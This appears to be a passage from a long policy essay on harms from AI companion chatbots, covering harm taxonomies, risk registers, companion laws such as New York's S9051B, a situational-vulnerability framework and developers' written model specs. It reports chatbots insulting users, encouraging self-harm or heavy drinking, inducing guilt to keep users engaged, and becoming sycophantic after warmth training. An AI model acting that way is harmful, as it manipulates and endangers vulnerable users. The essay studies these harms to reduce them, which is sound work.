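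These percentages are shares of the roughly 10,300 harmful excerpts, so the first row means that about a third of those excerpts, not a third of all Replika conversations, involved harassment or violence. Harmful excerpts made up 29.3% of the collection, but the collection contains only what users thought worth posting, and some users had given their companion an imaginary gun to see what it would do.

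Even 29.3% may be too high for these excerpts. The two researchers found harm in 454 (22.7%) of the 2,000 they coded in their random sample. Sampling error would account for only about two percentage points of the difference, so GPT-4o probably labeled more excerpts as harmful than the researchers would have.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the chatbot's roles by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. A chatbot that insults a user unprompted is a perpetrator, and one that brings up drugs or self-harm and makes them sound appealing is an instigator. When the user starts the harmful behaviour, a chatbot that joins in or offers help is a facilitator. For example, one chatbot told a user who wanted to drink heavily that it would be a pleasure to help. A chatbot that approves of the user's plan, or fails to object, is an enabler.

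The roles help a company choose a remedy. Unprompted insults suggest a problem with the training data, while a chatbot acting as an enabler needs a better way to recognise danger in what the user has written. The researchers also want to use the roles to assign responsibility, and say that an AI acting as a perpetrator bears the most. But a chatbot cannot pay damages or retrain itself. The company has to answer for all four roles, so it is more useful to ask what the company should have done in each case.

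Assessing harm from a list of behaviours also requires information about the situation. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) points out that validating a user's feelings may help in a harmless situation and do damage in a dangerous one. For example, saying "You know what's best for you" is kind to someone choosing a haircut but could harm someone who has decided to stop eating.

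### Human-like features and newer lists

Some writers start with the features that make a chatbot seem human. *All Too Human? Mapping and Mitigating the Risk from Anthropomorphic AI* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) lists 19 of these features, including a human voice, a claimed personal history, memory of the user and declarations of affection.

They consider these human-like features unlikely to cause harm in isolation, but the features can lead users to trust the system and become attached to it. Those users may then reveal private information, let the chatbot sway their decisions, or rely on it in a crisis it cannot handle. They may feel betrayed when it stops behaving like a friend, or guilty when they cannot meet its supposed needs. The team also describes three more speculative dangers for society: people may withdraw from one another, lose interest in views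 they don't share, and become lonelier.

The three approaches overlap. Akbulut and colleagues give "I feel lonely when you're not around" as an example of a human-like feature. Knox and colleagues would see attachment anxiety in the sentence and ask what caused the anxiety, while Zhang and colleagues might class it as control or manipulation. The approaches differ more over a companion that is affectionate, remembers everything and never says anything cruel or false. Zhang's list of harmful behaviours covers little of what such a companion does. Its affection and memory would both count as human-like features on Akbulut's list, which gives the company a reason to check how attached its users are becoming.

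Several other lists add to these. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) classifies each reply together with what the vulnerable user had just disclosed, which addresses the problem of context. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) includes effects on the user, such as a worse self-image, a loss of independence and "resignation", meaning constant isolation or disconnection. *CompanionSafe* (2026) breaks Zhang's 13 behaviours into 135 points to test.

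### Turning a list into a risk register

A company can use these lists to write a risk register, a table with a row for each harm. Each row records the likely cause, how many users the harm affects, how serious it is, what the company will do about it and who is responsible for doing it.

Suppose a team starts with "control" from Zhang's list and looks for ways its companion could control people. It notices that the companion says it is hurt when a user skips an evening. The causal map suggests that this happens because the company trained the chatbot to maximise time in the app. The team surveys users to find out how many feel guilty, and assigns an engineer to remove the messages.

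The team then has to decide what to fix first. In this invented example, it gives each harm a weight for its seriousness and multiplies the weight by the share of users affected. The result is the expected harm per user.

| | Guilt over a missed evening | Suicide attempt that the chatbot encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Users affected in a year | 10 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Weight | 1 | 5,000 |
| Expected harm per user | 0.1 | 0.05 |
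| Cases among a million users | 100,000 | 10 |

On these figures, the company should deal with the guilt first. Many people would find that appalling, and some would say the weight given to suicide attempts is too low. A weight above 10,000 would put them first. Errors in counting rare events can also change the ranking. If the true rate of suicide attempts is 3 in 100,000, their score rises to 0.15 and the order reverses. A company that has seen one case among 100,000 users cannot tell whether the true rate is 1 or 3 in 100,000.

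A fixed limit avoids this dependence on the weights. The company might decide that no more than one user in a million may suffer a grave harm, regardless of the scores. The suicide attempts exceed this limit tenfold, so the company must deal with them first and can rank the milder harms afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues similarly ask whether designers should rule out any feature that could lead to especially severe harm. The limit resembles a value dam, except that it is based on how many people are harmed rather than how many object.

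The moral argument for a limit is that sparing 100,000 people an evening of guilt does nothing for the ten who tried to kill themselves. People who think enough small harms can outweigh a grave one will reject this argument, but they still have a practical reason to accept a limit, because the company's estimates are very uncertain and a mistake about suicide is far worse than a mistake about guilt.

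However, a limit is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the company would have to follow about three million users for a year without finding a case. It can't set the limit at zero either, because no company could show that its chatbot will never contribute to a death. In practice, it would also need a limit on something it can observe more often, such as replies that encourage self-harm.

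### What the lists leave out

A company that looked only at its risk register might make its companion chatbot so dull that nobody became attached to it. Users would not grieve if the service shut down, but lonely users would get little comfort from it. The register would omit this loss, because the definition of harm that Knox and colleagues use excludes a mere failure to benefit.

Knox and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that designers weigh benefits as well. A companion can help someone rehearse a difficult conversation, for example, and the app Pengu encourages two people to look after a virtual pet together. The register could include a column for what users would lose from each fix. If Replika's makers had filled in such a column before removing erotic role-play, they might have seen the need to warn users. But a company should not use the column to excuse a breach of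 its limit on grave harm on the grounds that other users enjoy the product.

Harms that develop slowly are harder to include. *When Chatbots Accommodate* argues that companions cause harm that builds over many exchanges, which a single reply cannot show. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant agreement may weaken people's ability to listen and resolve conflicts, but their screenshots typically showed only a few exchanges, so they could not follow anyone for long enough to find out.

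A company can include a harm that develops slowly in its register if it also chooses something to measure. Knox and colleagues propose tracking signs of social withdrawal, and a randomised trial like the one suggested for the daily check-in could show whether the companion caused them. Some of those users will have spent a year with the product before the results are clear.

Lists can also miss harms that nobody has reported to the people who write them. Shevlin says that his own inventory is not exhaustive. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a taxonomy from social media comments and compared it with an expert one, the MIT AI Risk taxonomy. The comments included grief over the discontinuation of an AI companion. The expert list lacked this harm, although Replika users had publicly described much the same grief in 2023. The expert list did cover weapons development, which the comment-based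 taxonomy did not explicitly mention.

Companies should therefore keep adding harms from users' reports to their lists, and Zhang and colleagues recommend letting users flag harmful messages as they receive them. Reports will still miss some harms, since a teenager may be too ashamed to report a sexual conversation, and a man who has gradually stopped seeing his friends may not blame the chatbot.

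Speculation can fill some of the gaps, which is one reason Knox and colleagues read science fiction. They warn that criminals could copy someone's companion and threaten to torture the copy unless the user paid, a danger Ted Chiang has explored in fiction. A company has no data for scoring that threat, but it can still protect the companion's saved memories from theft. It should do so anyway because they contain the user's secrets.

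## Restricting human-like features for everyone, for minors or by situation

Many of the harms on these lists begin with a chatbot that talks like a person. A company could reduce these harms by removing human-like features such as endearments, claims to have feelings, or memories of what a user has confided. Some writers would restrict such features for everyone, while US states mostly concentrate on minors. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) would let a chatbot be warm in general but have it hold back when a conversation puts the user at risk.

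### The precautionary case

In *The Precautionary Approach to AI*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Evan Selinger argues that AI systems should have only the human-like qualities their tasks require. He thinks a chatbot can be pleasant, because people wouldn't use a repellent one, but shouldn't claim to be anyone's friend. When he asked one of ChatGPT's voices in 2025 whether they were friends, it answered, "Of course we are!" Two years earlier, ChatGPT had told him that it could not form friendships.

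Under this approach, a developer adding a human-like feature beyond the minimum would have to give a credible reason to think that it helps users and poses no undue risk. Harm-first analysis usually leaves a feature in place until someone connects it with an injury. When harms take years to appear, the choice between these approaches determines what companies may sell in the meantime.

In *Counterfeit Companionship*, Rick Claypool (2026) of the consumer group Public Citizen describes loneliness as a signal to seek other people. A companion chatbot that soothes the feeling may therefore remove a user's reason to go out, leaving them more isolated but less uncomfortable. Claypool accepts that some people benefit, but considers the chatbots unsafe as substitutes for human relationships, above all for children.

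One objection is that people enjoy novels and films without coming to harm, and could learn to enjoy companion chatbots the same way. Selinger replies that someone who chooses a horror film knows roughly what will happen and that the monster cannot reach them. The character Hamlet knows nothing about the audience, and the play ends, whereas a chatbot adapts to its user and can always continue. It may also serve commercial aims that the user cannot see. This reply is good when a companion remembers everything and never stops, but weaker when an adult plays out a vampire story for an evening. It also suggests giving companions some of the boundaries of fiction, such as an ending.

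Selinger's test is also hard to apply to companion chatbots, because seeming like a person is arguably their purpose. Warmth and memory may both be necessary if the product's function is to provide companionship, in which case the test forbids little. If its function is to relieve loneliness, the developer has to show that each feature does so.

Evidence suggests that human-like design affects attachment. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chatbot's human-like voice could encourage some users to become attached, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. The relationship-seeking versions increased attachment, which peaked when relationship-seeking was moderate. A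 company that only toned down its most relationship-seeking chatbot might therefore leave users as attached as before, or more so.

Xu and colleagues object that restricting human-like features for everyone would take companionship away from isolated people it has helped. They also doubt that the restriction would prevent the harm. "I understand, and I am here" sounds warmer than "That sounds difficult; here are some options", but a user could come to depend on either if the chatbot is always available.

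A colder reply can also hurt. One user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* complained that a chatbot had asked for the user's name right after being told about a wife's affair. Another user credited her chatbot with helping to keep her alive, and it had encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. She also felt guilty for not spending more time with it. Removing the chatbot's warmth might have spared her the guilt, but she could also have lost the help.

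### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

A milder restriction leaves the features in place but reminds users that they are talking to a machine. New York requires companies to do this every three hours (WSHU, 2025). Its law covers all users, whereas California's SB 243 requires three-hourly reminders only for users the company knows are minors, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California's reminder also tells them to take a break. Claypool puts average daily use of Character.AI as high as 93 minutes, so a reminder after three continuous hours would reach only unusually heavy users.

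The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that reminders protect even these users, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, which summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a person. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder that it isn't human might therefore increase the user's attachment.

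For a lonely person, a reminder could also be cruel. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, at worst, it could prompt a user to think of leaving this reality to join the companion. One young person expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide, though the message does not show that a reminder would cause such a wish. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo recommend research into when companies should send or pause reminders.

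Users' own accounts suggest that knowing a chatbot is not human does not always prevent attachment. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. The user knew it was not human but still grieved when an update made it distant.

Experiments give a clearer test of what labels do. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this kind of notice in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Each of 1,500 British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A random third saw no label. Another third saw a prominent label, both before and during the chat, saying that the content was AI-generated. The rest saw the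 same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included hiding its aim.

Participants' attitudes moved toward the chatbot's position by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with one. The label did not meaningfully change how warmly they felt about the chatbot either. In every group, at least 98% knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. Seeing the instructions, which did give them new information, cut the shift to 6.3 points.

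A companion could carry a similar notice, such as "This character has instructions to keep you talking." The notice would help only if the company told the truth, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such disclosures. They also tested a chatbot that argued about policy and that participants had not used before. A user might be less willing to believe such a notice about a companion he has talked to for a year.

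More general warnings may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,800 people who discussed a real personal dispute with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. They saw either no banner, the message "This chatbot is AI, not human", a warning about sycophancy, or that warning with an explanation of the harm sycophancy can do. Warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or whether they wanted to repair the relationship. People may have discounted the warnings because the chatbot was telling them what they hoped to hear.

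In another experiment, reported in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) had 46 adults read a description of Jackie, a Replika companion, and then chat with it for 15 minutes. Half read that Jackie merely simulated social functions and had no mind or emotion, and half read that its warm personality came from a deep mind and emotion. Those told that Jackie had a mind saw more potential for feeling in tune with it, although both groups' average ratings were below the middle of the scale. The description did not clearly affect whether people thought Jackie could inspire or fulfil them.

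This evidence is weak because the groups were small and an early check found no difference in how they described Jackie. Banks and Li also did not include a group that read no description, so it is unclear whether the talk of a mind attracted people or the denial of one put them off. They suggest that repeated reminders could deprive people of helpful company, but did not test reminders.

If the result holds up, stopping a chatbot from claiming feelings may be more effective than adding a banner to one that does. None of the three experiments tested repeated reminders in a long relationship with a companion. The laws that require such reminders are therefore based on a guess, as is the fear that the reminders will make lonely people worse off.

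### Protecting minors by law

The best argument for an age limit is that some harm isn't visible in any single conversation. A 13-year-old who chats with an endlessly patient companion may learn to expect the same patience from friends, even though nothing in her messages suggests she is in trouble. Xu and colleagues mostly oppose rules based on groups, but they accept this argument. They write that a child may absorb a model of relationships before she can question it, and that her age is the only warning available. An age limit also leaves adults free to choose a companion that would be unsuitable for a child.

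*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by September. All 12 require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, generally by requiring reasonable measures to block sexual content, prevent emotional manipulation, avoid rewards for engagement and give parents controls.

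Washington's law forbids a chatbot to tell a user of any age that it is human, while several other laws forbid this only with minors. Most of the protections for minors apply when the company knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor, but Colorado also requires the company to make a reasonable effort to estimate users' ages. Connecticut's law forbids a company to offer minors a chatbot if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, so the company has to consider what its chatbot could do as well as what it usually does.

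New York was one of the two states without special protections for minors. That changed on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

S9051B, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists 12 kinds of feature that companies may not offer to minors. The table groups them by subject.

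| Subject | What the chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Its nature | Suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
| Relationship | State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them; simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general later prohibits |
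| Emotional influence | Offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; flatter the user; raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote |
| Memory | Use health, well-being or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session |
| Engagement | Put keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety rules |
| Dangerous content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; produce or facilitate sexually explicit material |

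The law applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts customer service bots and research or technical tools if they cannot discuss anything else, along with systems that businesses use internally.

A company may offer the listed features only to people whom it does not know to be minors and whose age it has checked by an approved method. New Yorkers of any age will therefore get the minors' version until they pass a check. The company can accept a user's own word about her age only if she says she is a minor. Unless the attorney general sets a different rule, the company must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must also delete the information it collects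 for the check, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, make a company give up its profits, and have it destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on that data.

Suppose a 15-year-old writes that she is upset after a row with her mother. The chatbot can respond to the feeling she mentioned and suggest that she talk to an aunt. It cannot say that it cares about her or that it thinks her mother was unfair. If she says goodnight, it cannot say it will be lonely, a restriction that protects her in much the same way as the farewell requirement. The next evening, it cannot ask whether she and her mother have made up.

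New York's new law would also stop a chatbot from playing Sherlock Holmes as a living man for a minor, even if she knows he is fictional. The state has come close to banning companion chatbots in their current form for minors. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an observation by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, that the state's earlier law used unsolicited emotional questions to help define an AI companion. The new law treats the same behaviour as unsafe.

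### Objections to the age limit

Some of the law's terms are vague. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example, which Brinsa repeats, of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or illegal flattery. In Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Forum questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

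The law also covers anything the chatbot does "at any point" in a conversation, so one bad reply might be a violation. No company can promise that a language model will never produce one. California's newer law instead requires reasonable measures, which a careful company can take, though that distinction may not comfort a family whose child received the bad reply.

The memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. Suppose a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the chatbot might not be allowed to use the allergy information. Similarly, if a boy describes suicidal thoughts on Monday and says on Tuesday that he is giving away his guitar, the first message makes the second much more worrying. An exception for preventing serious harm would solve both problems.

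Letting users control the chatbot's memory, as Namvarpour and colleagues propose, would allow the allergy warning. But a teenager already attached to a companion would probably let it remember everything, which is a reason for the law's stricter rule.

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools, and that its vagueness raises free speech concerns. The first objection seems reasonable, since a general assistant that helps with homework isn't exempt. The assistant could still teach under the law, but it might have to stop giving some kinds of encouragement, such as telling a struggling student that her essay was wonderful.

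Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes checking every user's age and prefers a device setting that parents turn on once to tell apps the user is a child. This would spare adults the check and avoid giving companies more personal data. However, the setting would protect only children whose parents turn it on. In a survey that Claypool cites, two thirds of parents said they had "no idea" how their children were using AI.

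Any age limit depends on how well companies can identify minors, and New York's statute sets no minimum accuracy. Xu and colleagues call age checks imperfect but give no error rates. Suppose a service has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and its age check misclassifies 5% of each group. It would give 5,000 minors the adult version and 45,000 adults the minors' version. Those adults have a reason to complain and try another method, but a 16-year-old who has passed as an adult does not, so complaints would be a poor measure of how many minors the company had missed.

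Restrictions of either kind may also drive users to less regulated products. Xu and colleagues say that people who cannot get affection from a regulated chatbot move to open-weight models or role-play communities, but they offer no data. The grieving user whose companion became distant seems to have given up on it, though one person's decision is little evidence of what most people do.

Whether a restriction reduces total harm depends partly on how many users move to unregulated chatbots. If the restricted chatbot were perfectly safe and the unregulated one were five times as dangerous as the original, the restriction would increase total harm once more than a fifth of users moved. Researchers could look for this shift by comparing teenagers' use of unregulated apps in New York and neighbouring states before and after January 2027.

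### Responding to the situation

An age limit does not protect adults who become vulnerable. Xu and colleagues point out that a secure person may be in danger within a few months, after a divorce or a diagnosis. A legislature could extend the restrictions to more groups, such as bereaved or disabled people, but the list would never be complete, and it would stigmatise people in those groups who were doing well.

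Xu and colleagues draw on the philosopher Florencia Luna, who describes vulnerability as having layers that circumstances can add or remove. They propose to protect people in a "vulnerability situation", which depends on the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, the pattern of the relationship, and the product's setting, including its memory and constant availability, so the same person can be safe in one conversation and at risk in the next. Xu and colleagues identify five such situations, which can overlap.

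| Situation | What is at risk | How a caring reply can do harm | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Life or bodily health | Comfort delays the search for help | In an emergency, interrupt and say how to get help; in long illness, give practical support without treating every chat as a crisis |
| Emotional | The ability to manage one's feelings | Mirroring distress or reassuring endlessly makes it worse | Acknowledge the feeling before advising, and limit reassurance |
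| Cognitive | Sound beliefs | Agreement seems to confirm a delusion or a mistake | Separate feelings from facts and suggest ways to check |
| Autonomy | Control of one's own decisions | Warm advice gradually replaces the user's judgment | Show the alternatives and support the user's own reasoning |
| Relational | Ties with other people | The companion becomes the user's main outlet | Avoid endearments and claims of special closeness, and encourage other contact |

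Xu and colleagues use seven principles to decide what each situation requires. They take beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice from the earlier lists. They add respect for the user's dignity and her own account of herself, the promotion of ties with other people, and special protection for groups at higher risk. Users in these groups get more protection, but group membership alone does not determine what the chatbot may say. Xu and colleagues then use specification to narrow the seven principles into the requirements in the table's last column.

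The chatbot looks for cues in the conversation and works out which situations they suggest. It weighs the principles, taking account of any group at higher risk, and adjusts its reply. If the danger is immediate and severe, it escalates. It revises its assessment as the conversation goes on.

Four safeguards limit this process. The chatbot should infer no more than it needs for its reply. For example, it can decline to endorse a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on her without deciding that she has psychosis. Its assessment should expire with the situation and never become a lasting label. Users must be able to dispute the assessment, and their objections must be able to affect the outcome. Any intervention should be proportionate to the danger and, where possible, reversible.

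### A widow of 78

Xu and colleagues ask what rule should apply to a 78-year-old woman who lives alone, has congestive heart failure and is grieving for her spouse. Separate rules for older, ill and isolated people could conflict, and applying the strictest would restrict her most because she has the most problems. They don't work out what a companion should say to her, but an invented conversation shows how their method might apply.

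One evening, she writes that she stopped cooking after her husband died, that her ankles have swollen this week and that the chatbot is the only one who listens to her. Her grief suggests an emotional situation, and her remark about the chatbot suggests a relational one. Swollen ankles can mean that heart failure is getting worse, so there is a physical situation too. Her age and illness give the chatbot reason to take the swelling more seriously than it would for a healthy 30-year-old after a long flight.

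The chatbot first asks whether she is short of breath, because that is the most urgent question. If she is struggling to breathe, it stops discussing her husband and tells her plainly to call an ambulance. If she isn't, it urges her to ring her doctor about the swelling. It can then say that cooking for one must be hard after so many years of cooking for two, and ask who else knew her husband well. It should not agree that nobody else listens, or promise that it will always be there.

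She might answer that she spoke to her sister an hour ago and just wants to talk about him. The chatbot should accept this and listen. If she mentions a month later that she is singing in her choir again, it should no longer treat her as isolated.

The minimal kind of chatbot Selinger wants could give her the same medical advice with less comfort. S9051B would not protect her once she passed the age check. A ban on companion chatbots for everyone over 75 would cover her, but it would also cover a man her age who does a crossword with his chatbot each morning. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* supports distinguishing between them, noting that people who use a chatbot equally often may do so for casual enjoyment or may depend on it to manage their emotions.

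### Monitoring and mistakes

Protecting the widow this way requires software to search some of her most private conversations for signs of danger. Defenders can reply that the model must process her words anyway to answer them, and that the first guardrail limits what it may infer. But she asked to talk about her husband, and did not necessarily agree to have her emotional state assessed.

Assessing users' attachment creates the sharpest conflict with privacy. Xu and colleagues say that the warning signs appear only across many conversations, yet they also want assessments to expire. A company could keep the conversations and make a fresh assessment each time without saving the result, but it would then hold a long record of intimate talk, like the one put up for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy. Keeping the record on the user's phone would reduce the privacy risk. New York's memory rule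 would probably forbid much of this analysis for minors, even though their attachment most worries the law's supporters.

The chatbot will also make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 conversations involve serious danger, and the chatbot detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 900 conversations correctly and 4,950 by mistake, so fewer than one flag in six would be right. These mistakes matter much more if the chatbot cuts off a conversation or contacts someone than if it only asks a gentle question. The guardrail on proportion deals with part of the problem, but the company must also tell users what the chatbot has inferred, or they cannot dispute it. The seven principles leave out explicability, which would require this disclosure.

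In practice, the situational approach may be closer to a general restriction than it appears. Xu and colleagues describe relational vulnerability as nearly universal among long-term users of such systems, and their requirements for handling it include a calm tone and no endearments. Most regular users would then get a more reserved companion much of the time. A company that applied the framework strictly might produce a chatbot Selinger would accept.

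Xu and colleagues have not tested the framework on users, and they acknowledge that it requires more than current systems can reliably do. It would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator can look for endearments in a transcript but would struggle to prove that a chatbot had misjudged a widow's grief. A company that earns more from attached users could set its software to detect very little attachment. Fixed limits on guilt-inducing farewells and claims of special closeness avoid this problem because they don't require the company to judge the user's state of mind. The company could then reserve close reading of conversations for possible emergencies, when the intrusion is easiest to justify.

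## Whether written values change how a chatbot behaves

All five approaches produce text, such as a rule about goodbyes, a list of harms or a ban on endearments. That text affects a chatbot's behavior only if the company builds it into the model's training, puts it in the prompt or enforces it with other software. Even then, the behavior may not reflect the intended value.

### From a document to a reply

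Shevlin borrows the distinction between top-down and bottom-up design from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act morally. Top-down designers constrain a system with an established ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The theory gives clear guidance, but someone still has to interpret it in complicated situations. Bottom-up designers let the system learn from experience, so it adapts to context but may behave unpredictably. Other designers try to combine the two approaches, and Shevlin classes OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as primitive hybrids.

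OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's ratings of its replies, aiming to make it helpful, honest and harmless. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to sort replies into appropriate and inappropriate ones, and the appropriate ones become training material.

With either method, the model learns from judgments about individual replies. Suppose the principle is that a companion should not become a user's only support. Someone judging a single reply can see whether it is kind and whether it mentions other people, but not that the user has come back ninety nights in a row.

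Training is one of several places where a company can act on this principle.

| Where the company acts | What it could do | How this could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Write that the chatbot should encourage other ties | Nobody turns the sentence into training material |
| Training examples and ratings | Reward replies that ask about friends and family | Raters prefer replies that flatter them |
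| System prompt | Add an instruction to the companion's persona | Another line makes the character possessive |
| Filters | Block replies that urge the user to avoid friends | A subtler reply with the same effect gets through |
| Product rules outside the model | Suggest a break after a long session | The user dismisses the message |

The system prompt, which includes a companion's persona, is the quickest of these to change. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, explain that it takes precedence over what the user writes and that a company can edit it instantly, without retraining the model. In July 2025, xAI edited the prompt for its chatbot Grok several times in a week after Grok produced hate speech. The company blamed the hate speech on unauthorised changes to the prompt. A companion company could just as quickly make a character less cruel or more clingy.

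Users would probably not see the edit. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and many instruct the model not to reveal them. Developers rarely report systematic tests of whether their prompts work. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people, who overwhelmingly wanted to know more about system prompts.

### What developers have written

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

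OpenAI defines care, the value that sounds closest to companionship, mostly as good conduct. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz regrets that the company removed passages on kindness and loving humanity when it retired its style guidance, and he doesn't think love of humanity is a matter of style.

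The new rules on memory matter more to a companion's design. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that the model should not mention information merely because it has access to it. If a user has told it she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. This is what van de Poel describes as privacy as contextual integrity. The model must also not claim to have forgotten something unless it knows it has.

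In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to escalate emotional closeness on their own initiative through undue familiarity or flirtation. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older rule is probably still a fair guide to what the company wants.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users may override, so a start-up that builds a companion on OpenAI's model can change many of them. In the 2025 version, OpenAI justified giving developers broad latitude by arguing that those who restrict their users too much will lose customers. The risk of losing customers does not protect users from a companion that is too affectionate, since customers may well prefer one.

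Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we return to because the relationship is good for us, not because we feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts forms of reliance that the user would endorse on reflection.

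In a blog post that Shevlin quotes, Replika's makers described it as an AI friend that might help most those who feel lonely or depressed or who know few people. This is a claim about who benefits, and it gives the model no guidance on how to treat them.

### A request for an only friend

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has given up on people and wants it to be his only friend. In the closest example in OpenAI's 2025 document, a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight. In the approved reply, the chatbot offers to listen and asks what would help, while in the rejected one it says it wishes it could hold the user and calls them special.

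According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to encourage users to contact real people and professionals if they treat it as a primary source of emotional support. But the 2026 Spec limits how far the model may push. It can raise consequences the man may have overlooked and help him reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what he would decide as a decision he has already made. So it could ask who he used to see and what went wrong, but would have to accept that he may not want to ring them.

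Claude would probably reply in much the same way. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to support people who rely on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support. By Replika's description, the man is an ideal customer, and nothing in that description would stop a companion from accepting the role and never mentioning anyone else.

It is hard to know what a chatbot should do once a user has turned down its suggestion three times and says the suggestion is spoiling the conversation. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older loneliness example has the same weakness, because it rules out a reply that few careful designers would defend but doesn't show when encouragement becomes nagging.

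### How far conduct departs from the text

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from the company, gives an example relevant to companion chatbots. OpenAI had written that its models should treat the question of whether they are conscious as unresolved, but they often simply answered "no", which many people would prefer.

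Targeted training can bring a chatbot's behaviour closer to its written values. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that replies falling short of the company's desired behaviour in sensitive conversations dropped by 65–80%. If 10% of replies had fallen short before, 2–3.5% still would. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour itself, so the figure shows that training moved the model closer to the company's written standards but doesn't show whether those standards are right.

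Training for one value can damage another. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer replies and compared them with the originals. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They gave worse medical advice, endorsed conspiracy theories and more often agreed with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. They still did well on standard tests of ability, so a company that ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

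Models trained in the same way to sound colder did not lose accuracy like this, so the training itself does not seem to be the cause. One explanation is that warmth and agreement often go together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns the other.

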